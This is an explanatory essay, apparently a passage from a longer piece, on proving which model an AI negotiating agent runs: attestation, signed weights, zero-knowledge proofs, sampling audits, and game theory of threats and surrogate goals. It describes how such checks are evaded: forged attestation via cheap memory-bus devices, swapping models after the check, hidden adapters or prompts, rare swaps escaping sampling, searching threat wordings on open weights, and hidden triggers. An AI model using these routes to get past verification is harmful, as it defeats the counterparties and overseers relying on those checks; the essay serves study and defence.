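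Someone can usually lift the restriction, and a threatener can turn to that person instead. Schelling's vault protects the bank because nobody in the building can open it early. If a company's finance director can raise an agent's spending limit in a minute, the threatener will write to the finance director. The company then relies on the director's refusal instead of the agent's, which may still be an improvement because a person can call the police and may be harder to fool.

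Inability to pay, like a commitment to refuse, deters a threatener only if they know about it in time. The operator therefore has to advertise the limit, as the trucks in Schelling's example advertised their locks. A company that could pay would also want to claim such a limit, so a threatener has little reason to believe the claim unless someone else confirms it, such as the bank that enforces the limit.

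## Can attestation prove which version is answering?

Attestation can prove which weights a machine has loaded, provided nobody has compromised the hardware that produces the proof. It doesn't prove that those weights determined what the operator's agent did, because private instructions, other software or a person can still change the outcome.

Attestation is evidence, usually cryptographic, of which software and weights a machine is running. It lets someone other than the operator, usually the chip manufacturer, confirm the operator's claim about its agent.

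### One attested exchange, step by step

The usual method relies on protected hardware, which engineers call a trusted execution environment. It runs software in encrypted memory that the machine's owner cannot normally read or alter. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe a system of this kind for language models, built on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU (the chip that does most of a model's calculations). Suppose a supplier wants to confirm that a customer's negotiating agent runs the original weights of an open-weight model. With such a system, the exchange would go like this:

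1. The developer publishes a hash of the original weights.
2. The customer starts a protected virtual machine, a self-contained software computer. Before it runs, the processor measures its software, which means computing a hash of it.
3. The supplier sends a question together with a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The software loads the weights into protected memory and hashes them there. It then runs the model, and hashes the question and the answer.
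5. The processor puts the software measurement, the challenge and the other hashes into one report. A key backed by the manufacturer signs the report.
6. The supplier checks the signature, the challenge and the software measurement, then compares the weight hash with the one the developer published.

The challenge prevents the customer from replaying an old report. The software hashes the weights after loading them because the customer controls the disk and could otherwise switch the files after the check. The GPU also signs a report, but as *EnclaveX* (2026) explains, this proves only that the chip is genuine and running in its protected mode.

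The processor measures only the software, which in turn measures the model's weights, so the supplier has to know that the software reports the weights' hashes correctly. If the customer publishes the source code, the supplier can read it and confirm that it produces a program with the same measurement the processor reported, since a program that reported false hashes would have a different one.

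Chantasantitam and colleagues used a proof tool to confirm that someone who controls the host machine cannot forge or replay a report. The proof assumes that the hardware works as described and that nobody attacks it physically.

Hashing a model with 8 billion weights took about 27 seconds, and producing the signatures took about one second. These steps raised the time for a single answer from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. The time for a session of 50 questions rose only from 227 to 256 seconds, because the system hashed the weights just once. At the same speed, hashing a 400-gigabyte model would take about 12 minutes each time the machine started.

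A compressed or fine-tuned copy has a different hash from the original, but the system can attest how it was made. It hashes the original, the training data and the finished copy, and signs a record that the copy came from the other two by a stated method. Starting from the copy that answered, the supplier can follow these records back to the published original. The supplier would still have to test the copy to learn whether the change made it more willing to give in.

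### What a signature on the weight file adds

A hash is useful only if the counterparty knows it came from the developer. Someone who uploads an altered model can post a matching hash next to it. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, note that nothing on the model-sharing sites shows whether an uploaded model is what its makers intended. They announced a free tool that lets developers sign their models with a private key, so anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

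*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, which lists the hash of every file in a release, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and covers the whole list with one signature. If any of these files changes, the check fails. Fafuła lost a run because an altered model came with an outdated formatting file. Comparing the model's files with the developer's signed list could also expose that kind of error.

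The signature proves who published the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that an agent is running them. An operator can keep a correctly signed file on disk while its agent runs another one. Publishers of altered versions can also create valid signatures for their own files, so the counterparty has to check whose signature it is.

Maruseac and colleagues recommend checking the signature every time someone uses the model. This protects an operator who has downloaded the wrong file by accident. But the operator runs the check on its own machine, where the counterparty can't see it. To convince the counterparty, the operator has to run the check inside protected hardware or find some other way to show which weights produced the answer.

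### Three ways to prove what ran

Protected hardware is the only one of the three routes that already works for very large models with little slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models with the protection on and off, on a server with eight recent GPUs. The calculations ran as fast as before, and almost all of the slowdown came from encrypting traffic between chips. Standard software with the wrong settings lost 30% to 40% of its speed. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing a small slowdown, but they report that NVIDIA independently reached a similar result. They measured only speed and assumed that the protection was secure.

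The counterparty also has to trust the chip makers to design the protection properly and to keep their signing keys safe. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system, describes that system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, the operator supplies a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from that input. The counterparty can check the proof much faster than it could run the model.

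The difficulty is that the proof is slow to make. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a system called zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model would take about 18 days. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, but a model can process a finished answer in one pass, so a single proof could in principle cover many tokens. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs that cover 512 tokens at once, but they prove how a model was trained, so their timings are only a rough guide to how long it would take to prove an answer.

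Other researchers have reduced the resources each proof needs by proving less at a time. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes revealing the values along one path through the network, which the counterparty can check in about 12 milliseconds, though a single check covers only part of the calculation. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, and each proof is smaller than 4 kilobytes. Its tests went up to a layer width of 768, whereas large language models use widths of several thousand.

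With an open-weight model, the counterparty can simply download the weights, repeat the calculation and see whether it gets the same answer, so it does not need a proof that hides the weights.

Re-running needs care because two honest runs can differ. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The model usually still picks the same next word, but one different word can change the rest of the answer. Two widely used programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer a mode that fixes the order. *DiFR* instead tolerates small differences. The operator and the checker use the same random seed, the starting number that determines the model's random choices, so an honest operator should produce almost exactly the words the checker expects. The method can detect heavy compression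 of the weights within 300 tokens.

Statistical tests that work without the operator's help often flag a model as different when it has only been given private instructions. Re-running avoids this because the operator hands over its instructions, settings and seed. A company may not want a rival to see these, so a third party that both sides trust would have to do the checking. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which uses re-running to catch stolen weights leaving a data centre, suggests simple checking code, protected hardware for the checker, or several checkers run by independent teams.

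| | Protected hardware | Zero-knowledge proof | Re-running a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the counterparty has to trust | The chip makers, the measured software and whoever can physically reach the machine | The mathematics and the commitment to the weights | The checker, and the operator's record of its instructions and settings |
| Cost | 1–3% slower if well configured (Asad and Grunseid) | About 131 seconds for 512 tokens with 13 billion weights (*zkLLMPoT*) | About one extra run for each answer checked |
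| Largest model | 397 billion weights tested; the 1–3% figure comes from one with 229 billion | 13 billion weights | Any model the checker can run |
| State in 2026 | On sale from large cloud providers | Research prototypes | Practical for open-weight models if the operator cooperates |

### Why checking a sample can miss a swap

Checking every answer by re-running would roughly double the work, so auditors check a sample. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives a formula for how many answers they need. Let α be the share of answers on which the operator cheats, d the chance that checking one of those answers exposes it, and η the chance of missing the cheating altogether. Then

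N = log η / log(1 − αd).

In its example, the operator cheats on 10% of answers, and a check on a false answer has a 1% chance of exposing it. About 3,000 checks would catch the operator 95% of the time. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many answers the service produces, so the extra work is negligible for a service that handles billions of requests a day.

This works against an operator that cheats to save money, because it has to cheat often to save much. But an operator cheats very rarely if it waits for a threat before switching to a version that gives in. If one message in 10,000 is a threat, the same formula gives about 3 million checks, or about 30,000 if every check is perfect. A company's negotiating agent may not send that many messages in its lifetime. Test threats would catch the operator sooner, unless it recognised them as tests.

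### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can forge its attestation cheaply. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best known of these attacks. The researchers placed a home-made device between a server's processor and its memory, and used the data they observed to recover the key that signs the machine's attestation reports. The equipment cost under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work. With the key from an Intel machine that had the highest trust status, they could sign any report.

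They also passed off an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, and ran an unprotected language model program that still passed attestation. In the supplier's case, the customer could therefore run an altered version and present a perfect report for the original.

Two related attacks had come out shortly before. WireTap broke the attestation of older Intel servers, also for under $1,000. Battering RAM worked on both Intel and AMD systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*.

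The manufacturers replied that they had never promised protection against physical attacks. Intel left its earlier position unchanged in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that no update can repair the memory encryption in existing processors, so the weakness will probably last as long as the chips do. In December 2025, AMD did begin releasing fixes for a different attack that also needs physical access, even though it considered that attack out of scope as well. The fixes are listed in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

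Some attacks need only software, not physical access. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, forged attestation reports on AMD systems this way. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software can extract the root secret from which AMD's first processors with this kind of protection derive their signing keys. AMD had introduced keys tied to the firmware version so that an update would replace compromised keys, but someone with the root secret could presumably derive the new keys too.

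How much these attacks matter depends on who has the machine. Cloud customers normally worry that the cloud provider or an intruder will spy on them. Here the suspect is the operator, who gains if its agent looks like a refuser. The operator may keep the server in its own office, and a company that fears losing millions to threats could easily afford a $1,000 attack. If it rents the machine from a large cloud provider, it would have to get past guards and locked doors or persuade the provider to help.

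An ordinary attestation report doesn't show where the machine is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a practitioner's review, compares the large providers on this point:

- Google's reports for protected virtual machines contained no signature showing that the machine was in a Google building. Someone could run Google's published firmware at home and get a report that looked the same. Google was reportedly working on a fix.
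- Microsoft's reports include such a signature, but the processor measures Microsoft's own software layer, and outsiders can't confirm that the running version matches the published code.
- Amazon's Nitro system doesn't encrypt memory in the way Intel's and AMD's do. It produces a simple report signed by Amazon, so the counterparty relies on Amazon for everything.

Since the attacks, some services have begun to accept only machines at approved locations, or only particular processors they know are in secure buildings. Intel is also working on a general remedy. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard from July, defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The supplier can then tell whether the server belongs to a large cloud company, in which case a customer probably hasn't opened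 it up, or to the customer, who could have.

Running the same agent in several places would help further. Suppose a customer's agent runs at three cloud providers, and the supplier accepts a reply only if all three machines produce it. A forger would then have to compromise all three. The practitioner's review makes this point about accuracy in general, and adds that extra machines make secrets less safe, because each is another place from which a secret can leak. Open weights aren't secret, so they suit this arrangement. The machines would need the fixed calculation order that *LLM-42* describes, or unaltered copies would sometimes give different replies.

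### What a matching weight hash leaves open

Even a genuine attestation report with the right hash covers only the weights. An operator can change how its agent responds to threats in at least five ways without modifying the weight file.

| What the operator changes | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt, meaning the operator's standing instructions | "Pay any demand under $500" | The prompt itself, and its hash in the signed report |
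| An adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software combines with the original | Sales training stored in a separate file | A hash of every adapter the software loads |
| The sampling settings, which control how random the answers are | More randomness, so that a rare concession becomes common | The settings in the signed report |
| A wrapper, meaning ordinary software around the model | A program that pays before the model sees the threat | A measurement of all the software that can act |
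| The whole model, after the check | The original in the morning, an altered version in the afternoon | A fresh challenge for each answer |

Adapters are an easy way to hide a change, because much fine-tuning already produces an adapter. A company could train a model on sales conversations and load the result as an adapter, leaving the published weights unchanged, so the weight hash would still match.

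Attestation can cover most of these if its designers include them. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes reports that cover the original weights, any adapter, the system prompt, the input and the output.

The system prompt is harder to verify than the rest because companies have good reasons to keep it private. A matching hash shows that the prompt hasn't changed since the last check, but it doesn't show the supplier what the prompt contains. A customer could publish the part about threats and hide the part with its highest acceptable price, but the hidden part might contain an instruction to ignore the published one. An auditor whom both sides trust could read the whole prompt and vouch for the version with that hash.

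A common weakness in practice is that the model can be replaced after the check. According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, when the machine starts, and not for each request. If the measured software can't load a second model, one check may be enough while that machine keeps running. The counterparty still has to know that later answers come from that machine and not from another one. A fresh report for each answer would settle this. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' system, producing a report took about a second once the software had hashed the weights.

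### Tying the power to act to the attested system

An attested refusal is worth little against a threatener if the operator's other software can still hand over the money or other concession the threatener wants. The operator can reduce this problem by giving the attested system the only key that can authorise payments.

Suppose a company asks its bank to accept payment orders only if they are signed with a particular key. The bank hands over the key only after it has checked an attestation report and found the approved weights, prompt and wrapper. The key then stays in protected memory, where the company's own staff can't copy it. If the company starts an altered version on another machine, that version can agree to a demand, but it can't pay because it doesn't have the key.

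The parts of this arrangement already exist. NVIDIA describes releasing secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model, only to a machine that has passed attestation, and a payment key could be released the same way. A draft standard by Sharif ties a signing key to one running copy of a model and uses that key to sign each answer. A counterparty could then ignore any message without that signature, whether it came from an employee, a wrapper or a different model.

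The arrangement leaves some ways to give in:

- The company may have another account. It could also move money there before any threat arrives.
- Someone has to be able to replace the key when the machine breaks down, or the company couldn't pay its suppliers. Whoever can do that can also give a key to a version that pays.
- Someone with physical access might extract the key with the same kind of device that the researchers used in 2025.

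These gaps matter because, in the threat game, a threat is worthwhile once the chance of being paid, from any source, is above one in six. The bank can help by making a key slow to replace and by requiring approval from someone outside the company.

### Why the hash of an open model is more useful

When the attested hash belongs to an open-weight model, the counterparty can test the published weights privately, and the results apply to the agent it is dealing with. It can use the attested prompt and settings in those tests if it knows them. It doesn't have to rely on the developer's description of the model or on tests that someone else chose.

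A hash of a closed model is much less informative. If the hash is the same in March as in January, the counterparty learns that the operator hasn't changed the weights, but not how the model responds to threats. This can be enough for some purposes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes attestation for a system that assesses grant applications, where a record that the approved software ran is useful even though the model stays hidden.

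Developers of closed models can partly make up for this with attested tests. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system can run a model on a set of questions and sign a report listing the weight hash, the question set and the score. This added about 12 seconds to a standard knowledge test that took nearly eight minutes. A developer could use the same method to prove how often its model gave in to a published set of threats. But the counterparty could try its own threats only by sending them to the developer's service.

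Testing cannot establish how a model will respond to untried inputs. If a model refuses all of 1,000 threats drawn at random from a large collection, the counterparty can be 95% confident that the model gives in to fewer than about 0.3% of that collection. The result provides little evidence about other kinds of threat, such as one that arrives in the fortieth message of a friendly conversation. The original model may also have a hidden trigger from its own training, and any copy with a matching hash would have the same trigger.

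A threatener can also test many wordings of a threat on its own copy of the weights and send the target only the one that worked. Attestation makes this easier, because it confirms that the target runs the same weights. An operator can make the search harder by keeping its agent's prompt secret, but then honest partners can't see exactly how the agent works.

A short program is easier to verify than a model, because people can read it and work out everything it will do. The operator could put one inside the attested system, between the model and the payment key, that refuses to sign payments to anyone who has been on the approved list for less than a week. The counterparty could check that rule in an afternoon, and it would hold even if a threatener persuaded the model to pay at once.

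## What changes when some refusers can prove themselves and others cannot?

Suppose that attestation works, so a valid report reliably shows that an agent will refuse threats. This protects the refusers that can prove themselves, but it can make threats against the other refusers more likely. Once some agents have shown that they refuse, compliant versions make up a larger share of the rest, and a threatener who would have left the whole family alone may find the rest worth threatening.

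### What silence reveals

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argues that a seller who knows more than the buyer but may not lie gains nothing by being vague, and so discloses the truth. In the example, boxes hold up to 100 apples, and the seller can leave a label blank or write "at least six". A buyer who reads "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven could have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty.

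Economists call this unravelling. Kevin Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent students average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing theirs. The average of the silent students then falls to 2.45, which gives more students a reason to reveal their grades, and this continues until only the weakest student has no reason to do so.

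Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misstate them. The buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism" if the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something.

The argument also fails if silence can have an innocent explanation. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985), as Smith explains it, describes a model in which some managers have nothing to disclose and can't prove it. Investors can't distinguish them from managers hiding bad news. If half of the students had lost their transcripts and couldn't prove it, unravelling would stop at a grade of about 2.83. Students with lower grades would keep quiet, and employers would treat them as if they had a 2.83. Employers would treat students without transcripts the same way, even though their grades would average 3.0.

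Many operators of refusing agents can't or won't fully prove that their agents refuse. They may run the model on a home computer that cannot produce an attestation report, or on a processor whose signing keys attackers can extract. Others can attest the weights but want to keep the system prompt private. When a report is missing or partial, a threatener can't tell whether the operator is one of these or has an agent that gives in.

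### Sixty refusers with proof

Suppose 100 agents run some version of a model, and 10 of them would give in to threats. That is below the threat threshold of about 17%, so nobody threatens them. Then 60 of the 90 refusers attest. A threatener leaves those 60 alone and considers the other 40, of which 10, or 25%, would give in. Its average gain from threatening them is

100 × 0.25 − 20 × 0.75 = 10.

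It therefore threatens all 40. The 30 refusers without proof were safe before, and each now loses 150.

| Refusers that attest | Compliant share of the rest | Average gain from threatening the rest | Refusers facing a threat | Total loss of all 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 16.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 41 | 16.9% | 0.3 | 49 | 8,350 |
| 60 | 25% | 10 | 30 | 5,500 |
| 80 | 50% | 40 | 10 | 2,500 |
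| 90 | 100% | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |

The threatener starts making threats once more than 40 agents attest. At exactly 40 it only breaks even, and the table is based on the assumption that it makes no threats in that case. Losses are greatest just above 40 and shrink as more refusers obtain proof.

Attestation does not hurt the refusers who lack proof if the family is already above the threshold. If 20 of the 100 agents would give in, threateners already threaten everyone. When 60 of the 80 refusers attest, each of those 60 avoids a loss of 150, and the 20 refusers without proof are no worse off.

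Below the threshold, unravelling does not start by itself. A seller with many apples always gains by labelling the box, but a refuser gains nothing by attesting while nobody is making threats. Something else has to start it, such as customers or insurers who require attestation for their own reasons. Once 41 agents have complied, every other refuser that can attest has a strong reason to, because it would now lose 150 by staying silent. So it can be stable if nobody attests, and also if everyone who can attest does. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) reports a similar problem in a general model of disclosure, where someone able to disclose hard evidence may be worse off in some equilibria than if they had none.

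Operators can also change which version they run, whereas Grossman's seller can't change the number of apples in a box. If the operators of all 30 threatened refusers switched to compliant versions to save 50 per threat, every agent without proof would give in.

Operators of compliant versions have the opposite incentive if their hardware supports attestation. They can install the refusing version and prove it without losing anything. If attestation were easy for every operator, all of them would have reason to run refusing versions, and the whole family's refusal would be credible. A promise can't achieve this, because an operator could secretly swap in a compliant version.

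Attesting privately would avoid some of the harm to refusers who cannot prove themselves. If operators show their reports only to business partners, a threatener still faces 100 agents, 10 of which would give in, so it stays away. But a threatener could pose as a customer and ask for the report.

### Threats that come with proof

Few real threateners can commit themselves as firmly as the threat game assumes, but attestation could help them do so. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of conditional commitment to Schelling, who wrote that a player making a threat "must commit himself to a conditional choice". An attested program that does harm unless it receives a payment would be such a commitment.

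Suppose that of 100 targets, 10 give in to any threat, 60 refuse every threat, and 30 choose whichever option has the smaller expected loss. Without proof, those 30 put the chance that the threatener will follow through at 50%. Refusing then has an expected loss of 75, compared with a loss of 100 for giving in, so they refuse. The threatener, which can only bluff, collects 1,000 from the 10 that always give in and does nothing to the others.

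If the threatener can prove that it will follow through, the 30 give in as well. It then collects 4,000 and spends 1,200 carrying out the threat against the 60 firm refusers, so its profit rises from 1,000 to 2,800. The firm refusers lose 9,000 between them, although they behave exactly as before.

Attestation still suits refusal better than it suits most threats, because operators can switch off their own machines. If a company unplugs an agent that holds the only payment key, the payment still can't be made. But a threatener can call off an attack by unplugging the machine that would carry it out, so the target has some reason to doubt the threat. That reason disappears when the harm will happen unless the machine acts, as when the machine holds the only key to files the threatener has already encrypted.

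When an attested refuser meets an attested threatener, neither can back down, so both lose. A research agenda that the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026 gives a similar example, in which two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Checking the other side's commitment takes time, so both may lock in their demands before either sees the other's. A clause that withdraws the demand if the two clash may not help, because the other side could exploit it by demanding more.

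*Boomerang*, a proposed protocol for such cases, requires a delay before a commitment takes effect. At the end of the delay, each party confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make that choice depend on what the others have decided. The protocol helps only if both sides use it, and a threatener who expects to gain by committing first has little reason to adopt it.

### Revealing a secret on conditions

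Unravelling can fail when a party can prove its strength only by also revealing a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. One country offers a split without knowing whether the other's army is strong. The other could let inspectors in, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that is open to a sneak attack. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection, receive too low an offer and go to war.

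DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure depend on the other side's commitments. Each player submits a device, such as a computer program, that reveals the player's private information only if the other player's device has committed to the agreed outcome. In the example, the inspectors would learn the army's strength and its weak point only if their country had already bound itself to accept a peaceful split and not to attack. If a player submits any other device, the others reveal nothing to that player and punish it.

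They prove that such devices can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player expects at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. This includes every efficient outcome, some of which players cannot reach if they can only disclose unconditionally. But as with Tennenholtz's programs, the possible outcomes also include successful extortion.

A company with a private system prompt is in a similar position to the strong country. Revealing the prompt would prove that its agent has no instruction to pay threateners, but would also show a supplier the highest price the company will accept. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could send copies of themselves into a secure box, where the copies read each other's code and report only what each side has agreed to reveal. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

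If 20 of the 30 refusers without proof lacked it only because their prompts were private, a box like this could protect those 20. The remaining group would contain 10 refusers and 10 compliant agents, and the 10 refusers would still face threats.

DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their framework as an ideal that, when they wrote, neither human institutions nor AI systems could meet. The parties have to show that the code they share governs what they do. Attestation is meant to solve this problem. Separately trained neural networks may also be unable to understand each other's commitments. Agents from one open-weight family could have an advantage in understanding each other, since each side can test the other's published weights.

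### Making a carried-out threat less harmful

The Center on Long-Term Risk is working on safe Pareto improvements as an alternative to flat refusal. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. The aim is to make conflict less harmful while everyone bargains as if it were as harmful as before.

One example is a surrogate goal, which makes a company's agent treat a threat to burn money like a threat to harm the company. A threatener can then threaten to burn 20 of its own money rather than to spend 20 on a smear campaign. If 20% of targets give in, it gains an average of 4 per threat either way. A company whose agent refuses now loses nothing instead of 150, while one whose agent gives in still loses 100. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a surrogate goal does not hurt the threatener, whereas a commitment never to give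 in does. So the threatener has no reason to resist it if a company adopts a surrogate goal.

Surrogate goals do not stop threats, and a company that adopts one may be tempted to refuse more often because refusing is now harmless. If its agent gave in to money-burning threats less often than to ordinary ones, threateners would return to ordinary threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks that agents may have to make the same demands as they would if the other side had not taken part in the arrangement. It also suggests that an agent may need to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments.

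Another kind of safe Pareto improvement adds a fallback for when bargaining fails. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that keep their original demands but switch to a less harmful outcome if both sides propose the same one. An attested threatener and an attested refuser could agree that, if bargaining fails, the threatener will burn its 20 and leave the target alone. The target would lose nothing instead of 150, and the threatener would be no worse off. An agent bound to ignore every proposal from a threatener couldn't make this agreement, so a crude commitment to refuse could prevent it from making a better commitment later.

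In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let the players replace a dangerous game with a symbolic one. Their example is a version of Chicken in which each player can dare or swerve, and disaster follows if both dare. The players write their moves on paper, and binding commitments turn each result into real actions and payments.

| Moves | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the symbolic game |
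|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 for daring, 1 for swerving | 5 for daring, 3 for swerving |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic choice and should make the same moves. No result is worse for either of them, and most are better. They don't have to agree on who would have won the original game. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that such improvements were available much more often when players could also commit to paying each other.

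All of these arrangements depend on credible commitments, so altered versions can undermine them too. Before threatening to burn money, a threatener has to believe that this particular agent cares about the money being burned. If agents without the surrogate goal ignore such threats, then the less sure the threatener is that the agent has the goal, the less money it will be willing to risk burning.

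| Threatener's confidence that the agent has the surrogate goal | Chance that a money-burning threat works | Most the threatener would agree to burn |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20 |
| 90% | 18% | 17 |
| 50% | 10% | 6.7 |
| 20% | 4% | 0 |

The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes compensating threateners for this doubt. If the threatener is 90% confident, the agent could respond to a threat to burn 17 as it would to a harmful threat that costs 20 to carry out. If the threatener is 20% confident or less, no discount is large enough, and the threatener does at least as well with the harmful threat.

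An operator also has a much stronger incentive to secretly swap out an agent that gives in to money-burning threats than one that refuses threats. When the agent gives in, the operator pays 100 to prevent something that would not have hurt it, and it could save the whole 100 by secretly running a version that ignores such threats. By comparison, breaking a promise to refuse saves 0.5 on average when only stray threats arrive.

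Surrogate goals therefore need proof even more than refusal does, and a hash of the weights may not be enough. In the experiments by Oesterheld and colleagues, the method with the fewest side effects used separate code to translate money-burning threats into ordinary ones before the model answered, so an attestation report would have to cover that code too. With such a report, a threatener could make both kinds of threat to its own copy of an open-weight agent and compare how often the copy gave in. If an operator could not provide the report, the threatener would have good reason to make the ordinary, harmful threat instead.
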